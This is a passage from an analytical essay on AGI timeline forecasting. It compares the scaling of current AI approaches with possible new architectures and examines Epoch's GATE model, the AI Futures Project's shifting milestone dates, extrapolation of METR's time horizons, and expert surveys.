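A's requirement of 10⁶ times more effective compute is uncertain. Suppose it is equally likely to be 10³, 10⁶ or 10⁹. If effective compute grows steadily at 15-fold a year, B's chance of arriving first still averages 14%, because the effects of A arriving earlier or later nearly cancel. If growth slows to threefold a year after three years, the effects are less balanced. A then takes 8.2 years to reach 10⁶, but 5.6 years less to reach 10³ and 6.3 years more to reach 10⁹.

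The forecast changes much more if we allow that A might not work at any affordable scale. A one-in-five chance that A fails raises B's chance of coming first to 31%, the same as cutting growth in effective compute from 15-fold to threefold. People who disagree about architecture mostly disagree about how likely A is to fail, and data on chips can't resolve that disagreement.

### A model of the whole economy

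Most published forecasts describe A in detail and leave B out. *GATE* (2025), a model from Epoch AI, shows why this is tempting, since a single quantity, effective compute, connects everything in it. Investment buys chips and research, which increase effective compute. AI can then do a larger share of the tasks in the economy, so the economy grows and pays for more investment.

Progress in both hardware and software depends on research spending, and it slows as each approaches a ceiling. The link to ability is a formula for f, the share of tasks that AI can do. Let C be the effective compute behind the best model, R the amount needed to automate everything, and Δ the number of orders of magnitude between the point where automation takes off and R. Between those two points,

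f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log C − log R + Δ) / Δ

where f₀ is the share already automated. With invented values of 10% for f₀, 10³⁴ FLOP for R and 4 for Δ, automation takes off at 10³⁰ FLOP and reaches 55% at 10³². C also includes an allowance for letting a model compute for longer on each task. In the paper's example, 100 times as much computation at the time of use is worth ten times as much in training.

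In terms of the arrival model, GATE contains H but not S. New knowledge makes each operation more effective, but AGI never depends on an idea that might not come. An optional setting adds uncertainty by letting investors consider several curves that look the same at first, some of which level off before full automation. GATE's true curve always reaches 100%, so the possibility of a plateau can lead investors to spend less, but a plateau can't occur in the model.

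*GATE* distinguishes improvements that reduce the compute needed for existing tasks from new architectures that can do tasks no earlier system could, and it acknowledges that one measure of effective compute can't capture both. Important levels of automation could therefore come earlier or later than the model predicts. Users can replace the automation curve, so they could simulate a new architecture by lowering R partway through, but they would have to choose the date themselves. The model calculates a path from the user's assumptions and doesn't offer an official date for AGI.

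### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, does publish dates. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts a series of milestones, starting with the "Automated Coder", an AI that a leading company would keep even if it meant losing all its human software engineers. At its release in December 2025, the model put that milestone three to five years later than the group's earlier model had, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated.

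The model estimates how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires, then projects when a company will reach that level, with AI gradually speeding up the work. The AI Futures Project told a reader that the model assumes growth in compute and staff will slow in later years, which skews the forecast towards late dates.

The hard part is setting the requirement. At first the group relied on METR's time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two alternatives, one based on the revenue of the leading AI company and the other on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. They prefer uplift. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they extrapolate the excess over 1. Kokotajlo's central guesses were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, an excess that doubles every five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The excess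 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date in the spring of 2028.

The three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason to be somewhat more confident. This agreement is weak evidence because the same few people chose the inputs for all three, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges that they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. One of them looked at the results of a simple version of the uplift model before choosing his uplift inputs. The five-month doubling time also draws on surveys in which Anthropic employees estimated their own speed-up, which people tend to exaggerate.

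The group's dates moved considerably during 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The August update made them slightly earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated that METR's subsequent report on Anthropic implied a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November.

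All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI capable of automating all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their methods give these dates for the superhuman researcher:

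| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extrapolating AI's research taste (its skill in choosing what to try) | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolating the speed-up that employees report | Mid-2028 |
| Extrapolating the share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| The full model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |

The last method discards nearly all the simulations, since hardly any had predicted what METR found. If the acceleration has a cause that the model doesn't include, the remaining simulations match it by luck and are a poor guide to what comes next. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason their model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusion. *Quickly, There's No Time*, a reply to the update, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50% and suggests that people are reacting too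 strongly to one report. Cotra, whose 2020 forecast had a median of 2052, has also shortened her timeline considerably. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she writes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

None of this helps much in forecasting B. The AI Futures Project converts effective compute into points on the Epoch Capabilities Index by assuming that each tenfold increase in training compute adds the same number of points and that software research adds a steady number each year unless its pace changes. A new architecture could appear in this model only as a period of unusually fast software progress. The group says that treating training compute as a single number that determines ability "seems increasingly fraught". Its August update corrected the model so that a company must train a system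 before it benefits from better software. The same correction applies to B, because a team that found B's missing insight would still have to train a system with it. B would therefore arrive somewhat later than max(S, H).

The group also has a simpler method, which compares events with the AI 2027 scenario and adjusts the remaining dates for the difference in speed. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the measurable predictions were coming true at about 65% of the expected pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Yet by November the group judged that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. The two comparisons measure different things, but an adjustment based on the first would not have shown that this acceleration was ahead of schedule. This method can't compare approaches either, because the scenario describes only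 one.

### Extending the time-horizon curve

Forecasters can use METR's time horizons without modeling compute or algorithms. They fit a curve to the length of tasks that AI systems have completed at each date, then extend it to a length that seems sufficient for AGI. They assume only that the factors that drove past progress will together keep driving it.

The forecast date depends on the time horizon required as well as how fast horizons grow. In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of four hours at an 80% success rate. Reaching 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, would take nine doublings. If each takes four months, as Kokotajlo estimated in April, AI would reach that horizon in early 2029. Kokotajlo had just lowered the horizon he requires for an Automated Coder from three years of work to one, after Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. At the same rate of growth,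 that change brings the date forward by about six months. The AI Futures Project isn't sure that any finite horizon is the right requirement, and forecasters also disagree about whether the doublings will get faster.

The starting point may be wrong as well. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compares the curve with data that OpenAI and Google have released about their own staff's use of AI. On real work, models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure for vague instructions and faulty tools. Horizons estimated from benchmark scores were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Differences in skill explain part of the gap, because METR bases task lengths on the time a generally skilled programmer takes, and a specialist might be up to ten times faster. Benchmarks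 also favour tasks that a program can mark right or wrong, and much real research can't be marked that way.

Reaching a year of work from a 16-minute horizon takes almost 13 doublings instead of nine. A constant gap between the internal and benchmark horizons would delay the forecast by only a little over a year. Naam argues that the gap is widening, since OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. If he is right, extending the benchmark curve gives dates that are much too early. The internal figures may understate progress, though, because researchers may give better models harder tasks that take people no longer than the old ones.

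Time horizons have one advantage over the other methods for comparing approaches, which is that METR could test a brain-like or video-based system on the same tasks, as long as the system could attempt them. A breakthrough would then show up as a jump in the curve. But a curve fitted before the breakthrough can't predict the jump, and refitting it afterwards doesn't separate the effect of the new architecture from the effect of everyone's extra compute.

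### Asking experts which approach will win

Forecasters can use surveys to ask which approach will arrive first, although most surveys cover only when AGI will arrive. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked a closely related question in a survey for its 2025 report on the future of AI research. Of 475 respondents, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

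That result is evidence against treating A as certain to work, but it doesn't mean A has a 76% chance of failing. The 76% who answered "unlikely" could each have given scaling a 30% chance of working. The survey was also published before most of the progress of 2025 and 2026. Respondents also had to decide what counted as a current approach. Some may have had in mind a larger GPT-4, while others might have included models that learn from their own scored attempts, so two people who expected the same systems could have given different answers.

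A better question would specify a test for AGI and the boundaries between approaches. For example, what is the probability that the first system to pass the test will be a neural network trained by gradient descent, mostly on text and text-based tasks? The boundaries matter because developers already mix approaches. A model with attention in a quarter of its layers could count as a new architecture or an improved Transformer, depending on the definition.

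It would help to ask the same people how their answers would change if training compute grew only twofold a year. Someone who thinks compute sets the date should expect AGI much later but still expect today's approach to arrive first. Someone who is waiting for a new architecture should barely change their date. Someone who thinks compute decides which ideas people find should expect AGI later, and may also become less sure that today's approach will arrive first.
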